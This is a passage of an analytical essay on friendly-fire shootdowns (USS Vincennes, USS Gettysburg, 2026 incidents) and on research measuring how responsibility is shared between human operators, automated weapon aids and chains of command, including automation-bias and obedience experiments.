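On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser's crew shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

The Vincennes had Aegis, a computer system that connects a warship's radar to its weapons. Navy investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the system's recordings with the crew's memories. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew in the combat information centre, the room from which they fought the ship, had believed something quite different.

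The identification supervisor reported a military code that the crew associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The investigators thought he had probably picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his equipment set to that airport's distance while the airliner flew away from the airport. He also missed the flight when he checked a list of airline schedules. The tactical information coordinator, who kept others up to date on the tracks, then repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship. The officer coordinating air defence accepted these reports and passed them on to the captain, Will Rogers.

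Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he was directing the gun battle at the same time. Intelligence reports had warned him of a possible attack that weekend. One officer said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged it. But the aircraft had not answered the crew's calls on emergency radio frequencies, and everything else he heard suggested a fighter diving at his ship. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the Sides, had judged that the same aircraft was no threat.

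Fogarty's team concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and fixation on the task had probably distorted how people read its data. They called this "scenario fulfillment". Once the crew had heard "F-14", they unconsciously fitted later information to an attack they already expected.

The design of Aegis and the ship's preparation were at fault along with the crew, even though every number the system displayed may have been correct. Aegis did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so a sailor had to compare successive altitude readings in the middle of a battle. According to a later analysis, the system had changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for a distant American aircraft that was descending, so anyone who typed in the old number would have seen a descent. The ship was also poorly equipped to listen to civilian air traffic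 control.

Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. The American commander for the region wanted a letter of censure for the air-defence coordinator, but the Secretary of Defense overruled him, and nobody was formally punished.

### TADMUS

Around 1990 the US Navy began a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), to find out why air-defence crews make mistakes and what would help them. Researchers put naval officers in simulated combat centres, showed them aircraft that might or might not be hostile, and gave them too little time to decide what to do. They measured the officers' decisions and how they talked to one another.

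The psychologists Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty ran an experiment to test a short course on coordination. Teams learned to recognise signs of overload in one another and to pass on information before anyone asked for it. Some leaders also learned to give brief, regular summaries of the situation. The trained teams made better decisions in the simulator than untrained teams and volunteered more information for each request they received. The experiment is relevant to the Vincennes, where a wrong report spread quickly and nobody followed up the suggestion that the aircraft was a commercial flight.

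Other TADMUS researchers built a display that kept a track's history in view and showed the evidence for and against its being hostile. Experienced captains and their tactical officers using it were more likely to defend themselves in time against real threats, and they spent less of their conversation asking for basic facts. A sailor with such a display would not have had to work out from separate numbers whether Flight 655 was climbing.

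Researchers measured all of these gains in simulators. Mistaken shootdowns are so rare that nobody could run a trial large enough to show whether trained crews commit fewer of them. TADMUS therefore gives good evidence that teamwork and displays affect the kinds of mistake made on the Vincennes, but it can't show how many aircraft its methods have saved.

### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for air defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Late on the 21st, the cruiser's crew fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18s as they came back to land. The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles from the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group. Both people in the first jet ejected just before a missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

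The Gettysburg's problems began well before it fired. The ship had operated with the rest of its group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, and its crew had no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation, reports that Link 16, the data network through which ships and jets share their positions, failed for about three hours that evening. The Houthis struck back sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some of the returning jets to hunt drones. This surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

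By the time the jets approached, people on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed. They had tagged the two jets as "unknown". Until shortly before, the ship's radar had been running with reduced coverage because its helicopter was landing, and a radar plane overhead had problems with its own radar. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, had been failing on and off for weeks. TWZ reports that the people on watch didn't know it wasn't working.

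An example with invented numbers shows why that last fact matters so much. Suppose a crew thinks an unknown object is equally likely to be a friendly jet or an enemy missile, and that missiles never answer an IFF query. If working equipment gets an answer from 98% of friendly jets, silence raises the chance of a missile from 50% to about 98%. If the equipment gets an answer from only half of them, silence raises it to 67%. If the equipment is dead, no object answers, so the chance stays at 50%. A crew that wrongly believes its dead equipment is working will therefore be about 98% sure that a silent object is a missile, when the chance is only 50%.

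The group's lawyer was the first person on its staff to see that something was badly wrong, after noticing friendly symbols on what others had called a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. But the cruiser's crew had launched both missiles within about a minute, so even a quick order might have come too late for the first two jets. The delay was more dangerous for a third jet, which the crew had also targeted but did not fire on.

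According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), investigators found fault throughout the chain of command, including too much reliance on information from the ship's technology. They blamed the captain most heavily and called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), instead lists too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". Lack of backup here means that people who might have had doubts did not press them on the captain. Three decades earlier, TADMUS had tried to teach something very close to this kind of backup.

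The Navy removed Hodges from command in January 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports an unnamed senior official as saying that everyone involved had faced some action, which could range from losing a watch qualification to proceedings under military law. The official felt no obligation to publish the results. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he was partly to blame because he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

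The Navy later found that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. TWZ reports that the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started fifteen training initiatives. Hodges therefore lost his command over a decision that rested partly on a defect that many other ships shared. The investigators had considered this, and held that he could have understood and reduced both the equipment problems and his crew's lack of proficiency. That may well be right, but his superiors could have done the same, and because the Navy won't publish the penalties, outsiders can't tell whether any of them received a comparable penalty.

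### Whether the old failures came back

| Case | Machine | Crew | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Readings correct, but the display made a climb hard to see | Misread a code and reported a climb as a descent | Little means of following civilian flights |
| Tornado, 2003 | Software classified a jet as a missile | Accepted the label and fired, within the rules | Overly broad definition; known errors missing from training |
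| F-18, 2003 | Interference produced a false missile track | Tactical director did not realise his order would fire | Standby rule turned "get ready" into "fire" |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF and data-link faults | Took returning jets for missiles; too little challenge to the captain | Little joint training; fault reports not passed on |

On both the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, the crew was under real attack and expecting a particular kind of threat, a wrong identification spread among them, and nobody who doubted it managed to stop the shot. A person decided to fire in both cases, so having a human in the loop did not by itself prevent the mistake.

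The crews treated their machines differently in each case, though, which makes the problem harder to fix. The Patriot crews believed a computer that was wrong. The Vincennes's computer was right, but its crew believed one another instead. People on the Gettysburg relied on equipment without knowing it had failed. Telling crews to trust their machines less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved Flight 655. Crews need trust calibration, which means knowing when the machine is reliable.

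These four cases also come from a biased sample. Navies and armies hold large inquiries when a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, but seldom when an operator notices a false track and cancels it. The inquiries can be used to study how supervision fails, but not to estimate how often it works.

### The war with Iran in 2026

More cases have occurred in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, but no findings on their causes have been published so far. On 2 March three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, blamed Kuwaiti air defences in its statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) and said the cause was under investigation.

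Despite what that wording suggests, the shots may not have come from a missile battery. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed American officials, that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired three missiles soon after Iranian drones had entered Kuwait's airspace. If so, the stress and expectation of attack were similar to those in earlier cases, but a Patriot-style failure of automation was probably not the cause.

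A week later, an explosion over a residential area in Bahrain injured 32 people. The United States and Bahrain both blamed an Iranian drone. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, studied a video of the launch and images of the damage, and concluded with moderate to high confidence that an American-operated Patriot missile had passed over the area and caused most of the damage by exploding at low altitude. Bahrain then acknowledged that a Patriot was involved but said it had intercepted a drone, according to Military Times' *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (2026). Neither government has produced evidence of the drone. Both countries operate Patriots in Bahrain, so investigators would have to establish which country's battery fired the missile before they could examine what each crew member did.

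The latest case is an American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Two days later, the US command said in a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It is unclear whether anything hit the jet, and a full investigation is under way (Slayton, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, 2026). The Pentagon announced the same day that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" (Xinhua, 2026). The new term fits the Tornado, but it fits the F-18 in 2003 less well, because nobody had targeted that aircraft.

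## Measuring how much of the outcome is the operator's

Hawley thought that a poorly trained Patriot crew contributed almost nothing of its own. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Douer and Meyer, industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed a way to quantify such a contribution. Their measure covers only causal responsibility, not blame. It is roughly the part of the operator's behaviour that cannot be predicted from the machine's output.

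### From entropy to a share

The measure uses entropy, which is how information theorists express uncertainty. Suppose someone has to guess whether an operator will attack the next object on her screen or leave it alone. If she attacks everything, there is nothing to guess, and the entropy is 0. If she is equally likely to do either, the entropy is 1 bit, the most it can be with two options. In general, if X is her choice and *p*(x) is the chance of each option,

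H(X) = −Σ *p*(x) log₂ *p*(x).

Say the machine examines 100 objects and calls 30 of them targets. The operator attacks 27 of those 30, and also 3 of the 70 that the machine called harmless. She therefore attacks 30 objects in all, and

H(X) = −(0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.7 log₂ 0.7) ≈ 0.88 bits.

Now let the guesser see the machine's label, Y, before each guess. Guessing becomes much easier, because the operator usually agrees with the machine. The uncertainty that remains is the conditional entropy, H(X|Y). Among the 30 objects called targets she attacks 90%, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Among the other 70 she attacks about 4%, which leaves 0.26 bits. Weighting each figure by how often its label comes up gives

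H(X|Y) ≈ 0.3 × 0.47 + 0.7 × 0.26 ≈ 0.32 bits.

The operator's share is the remaining uncertainty divided by the original uncertainty:

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X) ≈ 0.32 / 0.88 ≈ 36%.

The score is this high, even though the operator disagreed with the machine about only six objects in a hundred, because a guesser who relied on the labels would hardly ever predict those six, and entropy gives rare surprises a lot of weight. Other operators watching the same 100 objects would get very different scores.

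| What the operator does | Share |
|---|---|
| Follows every label | 0% |
| Does the opposite of every label | 0% |
| Can only veto, and vetoes 3 of the 30 attacks | 17% |
| Attacks 27 of the 30 and 3 of the 70 | 36% |
| Tosses a coin for each object | 100% |

None of these calculations depends on which objects really were targets, so the measure reflects an operator's independent influence, not how good her judgement is. The coin-tosser gets the highest possible score because the machine has no influence on her, but she would be a dangerous operator. "Influence" also has a narrow meaning here, because an operator who reverses every label scores 0 although she changes every outcome.

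The result also depends on which objects the analyst counts. If the sample included only the 30 objects that the machine called targets, the label would never vary, so it could not help predict the outcome. Any operator who vetoed even one attack would then score 100%, including the operator with eight seconds and no radar of her own, if she vetoed attacks at random. The sample must therefore also include the objects that the machine passed over.

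The operator's share is also hard to interpret when she and the machine agree for good reasons. If an operator who sees every object perfectly works with a machine that is also never wrong, its labels predict all her choices even if she ignores them, so her share is 0. Douer and Meyer intend this result because they want to measure her unique contribution, and removing her would change nothing. But removing the machine would change nothing either, so a share of 0% for the operator does not mean that the machine did 100% of the work.

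### What the model predicts for weapons

Predicting the operator's share of the outcome before anyone has used a weapon requires a model of how the operator and the machine each decide. Douer and Meyer use signal detection theory, which describes how well each tells targets from non-targets by a detection sensitivity, d′. This is the distance between the average signals from targets and non-targets, measured in standard deviations. With a neutral threshold, a d′ of 1 means classifying about 69% of targets and 69% of non-targets correctly. A d′ of 2.3 raises both to about 87%.

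In the model, the machine and the operator look at different properties of each object, such as its radar return and its visible shape. The operator sees the machine's label and combines it with her own evidence. A "target" label lowers the threshold of evidence she needs before attacking, and a "not a target" label raises it. The more accurate the machine, the further apart these two thresholds should be.

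When the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, her share of the outcome falls below 20%, and beyond three times it is close to 0. When her sensitivity is more than three times the machine's, her share is almost 100%. When the two are equal, her share is 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor machine's labels give even a poor operator little useful information.

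These figures describe an operator who does everything right. Her share is low because she rightly defers to a system that judges better than she does. This is a problem for policies that promise to keep a human in the loop, since her share will keep shrinking as the software improves, even if her duties stay the same. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". Their conclusion is weaker because machines are not always the better judges. The operator's share depends on the ratio of her sensitivity to the machine's, and an operator who knows that the farmers on a certain road drive old army lorries may well have the higher sensitivity there.

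They also found that in-the-loop and on-the-loop control can receive exactly the same score. In their model, the operator decides whether to attack each object, and the weapon carries out her decision. The information flow is the same whether she chooses to attack by pressing a button or by leaving one alone.

This holds only when time is ignored. With enough time, the operator in the table who can only veto, and who rejects one in ten of the machine's 30 targets, has a share of 17% under either arrangement. But if she is too slow to decide about 10 of the 30, her share depends on the arrangement. If the weapon waits for approval, those 10 attacks don't happen, the total falls to 18, and her share rises to about 43%. If the weapon fires unless she stops it, all 10 go ahead, the total is 28, and her share drops to about 12%. Her eyesight and judgement are the same in both cases. The 43% doesn't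 show that she is good at the job, since most of it comes from being slow.

Several other assumptions limit how far the predictions apply to real weapons. For them to apply fully, the operator must know how accurate the machine is, which the Patriot crews' training had not covered, and must agree with its designers on how bad each kind of mistake is. Her evidence must be independent of the machine's, which is doubtful if both come from the same camera picture. She must be able to order an attack on something the machine classifies as harmless, which many systems would not allow. The probabilities must also stay constant, though operators learn and tire and an enemy changes tactics. Douer and Meyer acknowledge most of these limits and advise checking how much the results change when the inputs do.

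### Students, rectangles and a machine that was better than they were

Real people may not defer as much as a perfectly rational operator would. Douer and Meyer (2019) tested this in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* by giving 60 students a simulated factory job. The students saw rectangles on a screen, which stood for products, and had to accept or reject each one. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped. A small square also turned red or green to show how a machine had classified the item. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

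The size of the overlap determined each student's sensitivity, so the "weak" students were ordinary students given a harder task. Every student worked on 100 rectangles with a poor machine and 100 with a good one. The first 50 in each set were for learning.

| Student's d′ | Machine's d′ | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
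| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted the order correctly, and three of its four predictions were reasonably close. The exception was the case that matters most for advanced weapons, a weak operator working with a good machine. Students in that case should have left nearly everything to the machine, but they overrated their own ability and determined almost half of the outcome themselves.

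The weak students working with the good machine reached a sensitivity of 2.0, while the machine alone had 2.3. With a neutral threshold, that means about 84 correct decisions in a hundred instead of 87. The students would have scored better if they had ignored the rectangles and copied the coloured square. A larger human share can therefore be a sign that something is going wrong, which matters for any weapons policy that would set a minimum share.

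In a second experiment, 30 more students did the hard task with a good machine set to two different thresholds. One matched the students' own incentives. The other was so cautious about defects that the square turned red for 99.6% of defective items and 65% of good ones, so about half of all red squares were false alarms. The predicted share was 12% with the matching threshold and 73% with the cautious one. The measured shares were 43% and 85%.

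Both versions of the machine were equally able to tell good items from bad. Changing only the threshold multiplied the operator's predicted share of the outcome by six. Whoever configures a weapon therefore partly determines how much of the outcome will be the operator's. An operator who suddenly starts overruling the machine much more often may be doing her job well, and questions about the increase should go to whoever changed the setting.

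Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and measured shares across the six conditions of the two experiments. The predictions ranked the conditions impressively well, but a correlation does not show whether the predicted shares are the right size, and in two conditions the predicted share was 12% when people's actual share was over 40%. The students learned after every rectangle whether they had been right. An air-defence crew may serve for years without a real engagement to learn from, so their confidence could be even further off, whether too high or too low.

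### How people judge their own share and other people's

The students' ratings of their own contribution closely followed their measured shares, but depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they had actually contributed. If that carries over to weapons, an operator who has heard that her system is superb will tend to feel that little is up to her, even when it is performing badly.

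Observers are less aware than operators of how much a better machine reduces the operator's responsibility. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2020), Douer and Meyer repeated the hard task with 30 pairs of students, one working while the other watched from behind. The measured shares were much as before, at 81% with the poor machine (predicted 69%) and 49% with the good one (predicted 12%). On a seven-point scale, those doing the work rated their own responsibility at 4.5 with the poor machine and 2.5 with the good one. The observers' ratings fell less, from 4.2 to 3.1. They recognized that the good machine was better but underestimated how much it reduced the worker's role.

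The workers were also biased, rating the poor machine as worse than themselves although it performed exactly as well as they did.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure at an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor indicates that a tank is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor indicates that a full tank is empty, and flushing it ruins the milk. To check a tank in person, the operator has to make a 15-minute trip and climb a ladder.

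An alert that a tank is empty is right 99.975% of the time. Operators thought they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about nine times in ten. So even when an operator believes the tank is full after an alert, there is about a 99.8% chance that it is empty. Checking costs 750 shekels in lost production if the tank is empty, and flushing costs about 5,040 if it is full, so in that case checking would waste about 748 shekels on average and flushing about 11. The best policy is always to flush after an alert, and an operator who follows it has a share of 0 in the outcome.

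Douer and colleagues then described a case to five people at the factory. During a busy shift, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought the man in the story bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker held him fully or almost fully responsible. In another version, the operator suspected a false alarm and went to check, but the tank was empty after all. Three of those four still considered him responsible for the delay.

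With five respondents, this result is anecdotal, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also cites the experiment with 60 students as evidence of the same bias against other people, but in the final version of that experiment, students rated others much as they rated themselves.

The managers also had a better point than the calculation suggests. In the story, the supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and a tank lasts about four hours. The operator could have called him, which takes almost no effort, but the calculation includes only two options, flushing or climbing the ladder. It also averages over every alert in the month, while the managers were judging one alert about a tank that someone had just filled. An average share of 0 therefore doesn't settle how much of the outcome was up to the operator that morning.

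People seem to judge drivers similarly. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports an experiment in which people rated how responsible a driver, a partly automated car and its manufacturer were for a crash. They blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

### Scoring a single past decision

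Entropy has to be estimated from many events, but an inquiry usually examines only one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore adds two scores for a single decision. The first estimates how much of the information behind the decision was the operator's own, and the second estimates how reasonable her action was.

In their worked example, put in air-defence terms, one aircraft in five is hostile. The machine labels an aircraft hostile, and given its known error rates, the label alone implies a 72% chance that it is. The operator's own observation, taken alone, implies a 1% chance. Combining the two correctly gives 8%.

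That 8% is much closer to her estimate than to the machine's. Douer and Meyer measure the gaps with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical probability estimates to 1 for completely incompatible ones. The combined estimate is 0.58 from the machine's and 0.16 from hers. Her share of the information is the distance from the machine's estimate divided by the sum of both distances, or about 79% using the unrounded distances.

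The operator holds fire on an aircraft that, on the evidence, has an 8% chance of being hostile, and it turns out to be hostile. With payoffs of 10 points for any correct decision, −10 for attacking a harmless aircraft and −20 for missing a hostile one, holding fire was worth 7.6 points on average and attacking −8.4. Holding fire therefore gets the top score for reasonableness. The decision was mostly hers, and it was the right one on the evidence even though it ended badly.

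An inquiry needs to keep those three facts apart because hindsight can easily bias its judgment. The crew that shot down the Tornado had little to go on except the computer's label, so their information score would be close to 0. Scoring how reasonable their shot was would also require knowing how often that label was wrong and putting a value on a friendly jet compared with the crew's own lives.

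The reasonableness score has a technical weakness, too. If U is the expected value of an action, the score is

e^(U(chosen) − U(best)).

In one case that Douer and Meyer describe, two actions are almost equally good, and the slightly worse one scores 78%. But the payoffs are in arbitrary units, and if an analyst multiplied them all by ten, the same action would score about 9%. The score reliably shows which action was best, but the figure for a second-best action means little unless people agree on the scale beforehand. Investigators also can't observe what the operator believed. The 8% is what a perfect reasoner would have concluded, and she may have held fire for some other reason.

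### When several people share the decision

So far there has been one operator and one machine. For groups, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different measure, which Douer and Meyer summarise. A person's choice is pivotal if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. Let N be the smallest number of other changes, mainly to other people's choices, that would make this person's choice pivotal. The person's responsibility is then

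1 / (N + 1).

Suppose three officers vote on a launch that needs two yes votes, and all three vote yes. No single officer could have prevented the launch by voting no. But if one had voted no, either of the other two could have prevented it by also voting no. So N is 1, and each officer scores 1/2. The score changes with the number of votes required, even if all three officers vote yes each time.

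| Votes needed to launch | N for each officer | Each officer's score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Two | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| One | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |

These sums show that responsibility, measured this way, isn't a fixed total that people divide among themselves. The same is true of stopping an attack. If any of three supervisors could have aborted and none did, each of them was pivotal, and each scores 1. With ten supervisors, each would still score 1, so adding a supervisor with her own stop button doesn't reduce anyone else's responsibility.

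Requiring several supervisors to act together to stop an attack dilutes each one's responsibility. If two of three supervisors have to press the stop button and nobody does, each scores 1/2. If three of five have to press it, each scores 1/3. An army that wants every supervisor to be fully responsible for an attack should therefore let each of them stop it alone, and accept that one nervous supervisor can also stop a justified attack.

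The two measures can give opposite results for the same person. The operator with eight seconds could have saved the friendly aircraft by pressing her button, so her pivotality score is 1. If over many alerts she always does what the label suggests, her entropy share is 0. Both scores can be correct because pivotality concerns one outcome with everyone else's actions held fixed, while the entropy share concerns how much she alters the pattern over many outcomes. At a hearing, the prosecutor would probably cite her pivotality score and her lawyer would probably cite her entropy share. Neither would settle the case, since the law can hold people liable for neglecting a duty even if they had little influence.

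The entropy formula can also be applied to a second supervisor. Suppose two people watch the same screen, both must approve each attack, and they always agree. Anyone who knows one person's choice can predict the outcome perfectly, so each person's unique share is 0. By pivotality, though, each is fully responsible for every attack they approve, with a score of 1, because either could have refused. The second supervisor would add something under the entropy formula only if she had different information or a habit of disagreeing, and the crew of the Gettysburg seems to have had neither.

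Pivotality doesn't measure what people knew or how long they had to decide, so a supervisor who was asleep scores the same as one who deliberated until the last second. It also gives a score of 1 to everyone whose refusal would have prevented the attack. In the mission with twelve drones, that includes the legal reviewer, the configurer and the commander. An inquiry can use these scores to answer anyone who claims that somebody else was responsible, but not to decide whom to question first. Douer and Meyer reject pivotality as a tool for designing systems, because it applies to a known set of actions and cannot account for chance.

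In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies in which 628 people judged stories about humans and machines acting together, including some about military decisions. People blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. In the last study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. The public may therefore blame a supervisor less if it learns that the software misbehaved, even if her stop button worked throughout.

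## How shared control changes the people who share it

Douer and Meyer's formulas treat a person's ability as fixed. But people may watch less carefully when a machine or a colleague is watching too, and may feel less responsible for a harmful act when someone else ordered it. Psychologists have tested both ideas, mostly on students doing tasks much simpler than air defence.

### A second person at the console

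In the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka ran experiments for NASA on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while also watching gauges and a map. An automated aid told them when a gauge or the map needed a response. The students knew that the aid sometimes missed an event or announced one that hadn't happened, and that the gauges and map were always right.

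In *Automation*, Skitka first compared 80 students working with and without the aid. The aid helped overall, as students with it responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for those without. But of the six events the aid failed to announce, students with it missed 2.4 on average, while the others missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.9 of them on average.

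These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Even so, they relied on it more than their own estimate justified. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, although they said this afterwards and may have been explaining mistakes they had noticed.

The second experiment tested whether a partner helps. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs, with a "pilot" at the controls and a "co-pilot" who shared the monitoring and also did multiplication problems. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid against the gauges and the map, and told a second group that they had to. A third group was also told that they had to check, and learned about the two typical errors, missing what the aid misses and following it when it is wrong. Half of the students also saw the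 word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

Only the lesson about the two errors made a reliable difference, and it reduced only the number of wrong instructions that students followed. Students who had the lesson followed an average of 2.6 out of six, compared with 3.3 for those told they must check and 3.8 for those told they could. The "Verify" prompt and the partner had no measurable effect. Missed events averaged 1.85 out of six, and neither the lesson nor the other instructions reduced them.

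If two people each independently missed 31% of the unannounced events (1.85 out of six), they would both miss only about 10%. The pairs did no better than people working alone, so the co-pilot's attention must have lapsed at much the same moments as the pilot's, or the co-pilot noticed things and didn't speak up. The multiplication problems probably contributed, but a second supervisor in a real command post has other work too. The result, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in an aviation journal in 2000, suggests that armies can't count on making a weapon safer by having another person watch the same screen.

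### Having to answer for the result

In a companion experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the same three psychologists told some students that they would have to answer for how they did. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors.

The result was weaker with professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots in a simulator and made some of them accountable. This had no significant effect, perhaps because most professionals already expect to answer for their mistakes and another reminder adds little. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. The researchers found this pattern only after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to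 feel accountable. Wilkins notes in a thesis on accountability and automation that there is little other research on the question.

### Giving orders and taking them

If a feeling of accountability makes people more careful, it matters who in a chain of command has that feeling. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) studied this in *Only giving orders?* with groups of three women who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent pressed one of two keys, one of which gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent five cents. In some rounds the agent chose freely while the commander watched, and in others the commander gave the order and earned five cents as well.

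The researchers wanted to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling an action and its effects. Asking people directly is unreliable because they know what they ought to say, so the researchers played a tone a fraction of a second after each keypress and asked every participant to estimate the delay. People usually judge this delay to be shorter when they press the key deliberately than when something moves their finger for them, so researchers treat a longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

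Agents estimated 437 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 487 when they followed orders. Commanders estimated 477 when they gave the order and 475 when they watched. By this measure, obeying weakened the agents' sense of agency without a matching gain for the commanders.

Perhaps this was only because commanders spoke while agents pressed keys. In a second experiment, commanders sent their orders by keypress and estimated the delay from their own key to the tone. Their estimates were again no different when the agent had to obey than when the agent could refuse. (This delay included the time the agent took to react, which made it longer and more variable.)

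Commanders did say they felt responsible when Caspar and colleagues asked them directly. A later experiment, reported in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), added a simple machine that pressed whichever button the commander chose. It also had people pass on the experimenter's orders.

| What the person did | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|
| Chose freely and pressed the key (2018) | 89% and 83% |
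| Gave orders that a person had to obey (2018) | 82% and 90% |
| Gave orders that a person could refuse (2018) | 42% |
| Obeyed an order (2018) | 41% and 37% |
| Gave orders to a machine (2022) | 86% |
| Gave orders to a person (2022) | 76% |
| Passed on someone else's order (2022) | 56% |

(Where there are two figures, they come from the two experiments of 2018.)

The 48 people in the 2022 experiment felt most responsible when a machine carried out their orders, probably because they had nobody to share the responsibility with. Those who felt more responsible also ordered fewer shocks. The time estimates did not differ between the three positions.

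The 2018 experiments also had a result that nobody had predicted. In the first, people gave slightly more shocks as commanders than as free agents, but in the second they gave more as agents, 36 out of a possible 60 compared with 31 as commanders. Caspar and colleagues suggest that this was because the victim in the second experiment couldn't tell whether a shock was the agent's idea or the commander's, so agents could appear to be following orders. That is a guess made after seeing the data, but if it is right, clear records of who made each decision would affect how people behave during an operation as well as help the inquiry afterwards.

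### Cadets, privates and officers

Soldiers take orders every day, so they may react differently from students. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, ran a similar test at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, with the experimenter giving the orders. They first compared 38 first-year officer cadets with 39 civilian students. The civilians' time estimates grew longer under orders, as before. The cadets' estimates hardly changed, because they were already long when the cadets chose freely. The results were the same whether a uniformed captain or a civilian scientist gave the orders.

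A second study compared 28 junior cadets, 27 privates and 30 new lieutenants with about five years of officer training. The lieutenants had a stronger sense of agency than the privates when they chose freely, but under orders the three groups' time estimates did not differ reliably. The researchers also recorded how strongly the brain responded about a tenth of a second after the tone, as a sign of how fully people process the results of their actions. This response was strong in the lieutenants and weak in the privates, whether or not they were under orders. In the junior cadets, it was strong when they chose freely and weaker when they obeyed orders.

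Caspar and colleagues suggest that officer training, which stresses accountability, restores the sense of agency that years of taking orders weaken. They call this tentative because they compared different people at one point in time rather than following anyone through training. The lieutenants also had master's degrees, while a private needs only a primary school certificate. Junior cadets who stayed had a weaker sense of agency than those who left, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that only people with a strong sense of agency stay long enough to become officers.

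An army may most need the person with the stop button to be willing to refuse. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, told 53 Belgian officer cadets and 56 civilians to give shocks, but said they didn't have to obey. The cadets refused less often. In one of two sessions, 62% of cadets and 75% of civilians refused at least a tenth of the orders to give a shock. Five civilians, but no cadets, regularly gave shocks after being told not to. Cadets with a stronger sense of agency refused more often. Soldiers would probably refuse less often in war, because commanders rarely give them explicit permission to.

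### What these measures can show

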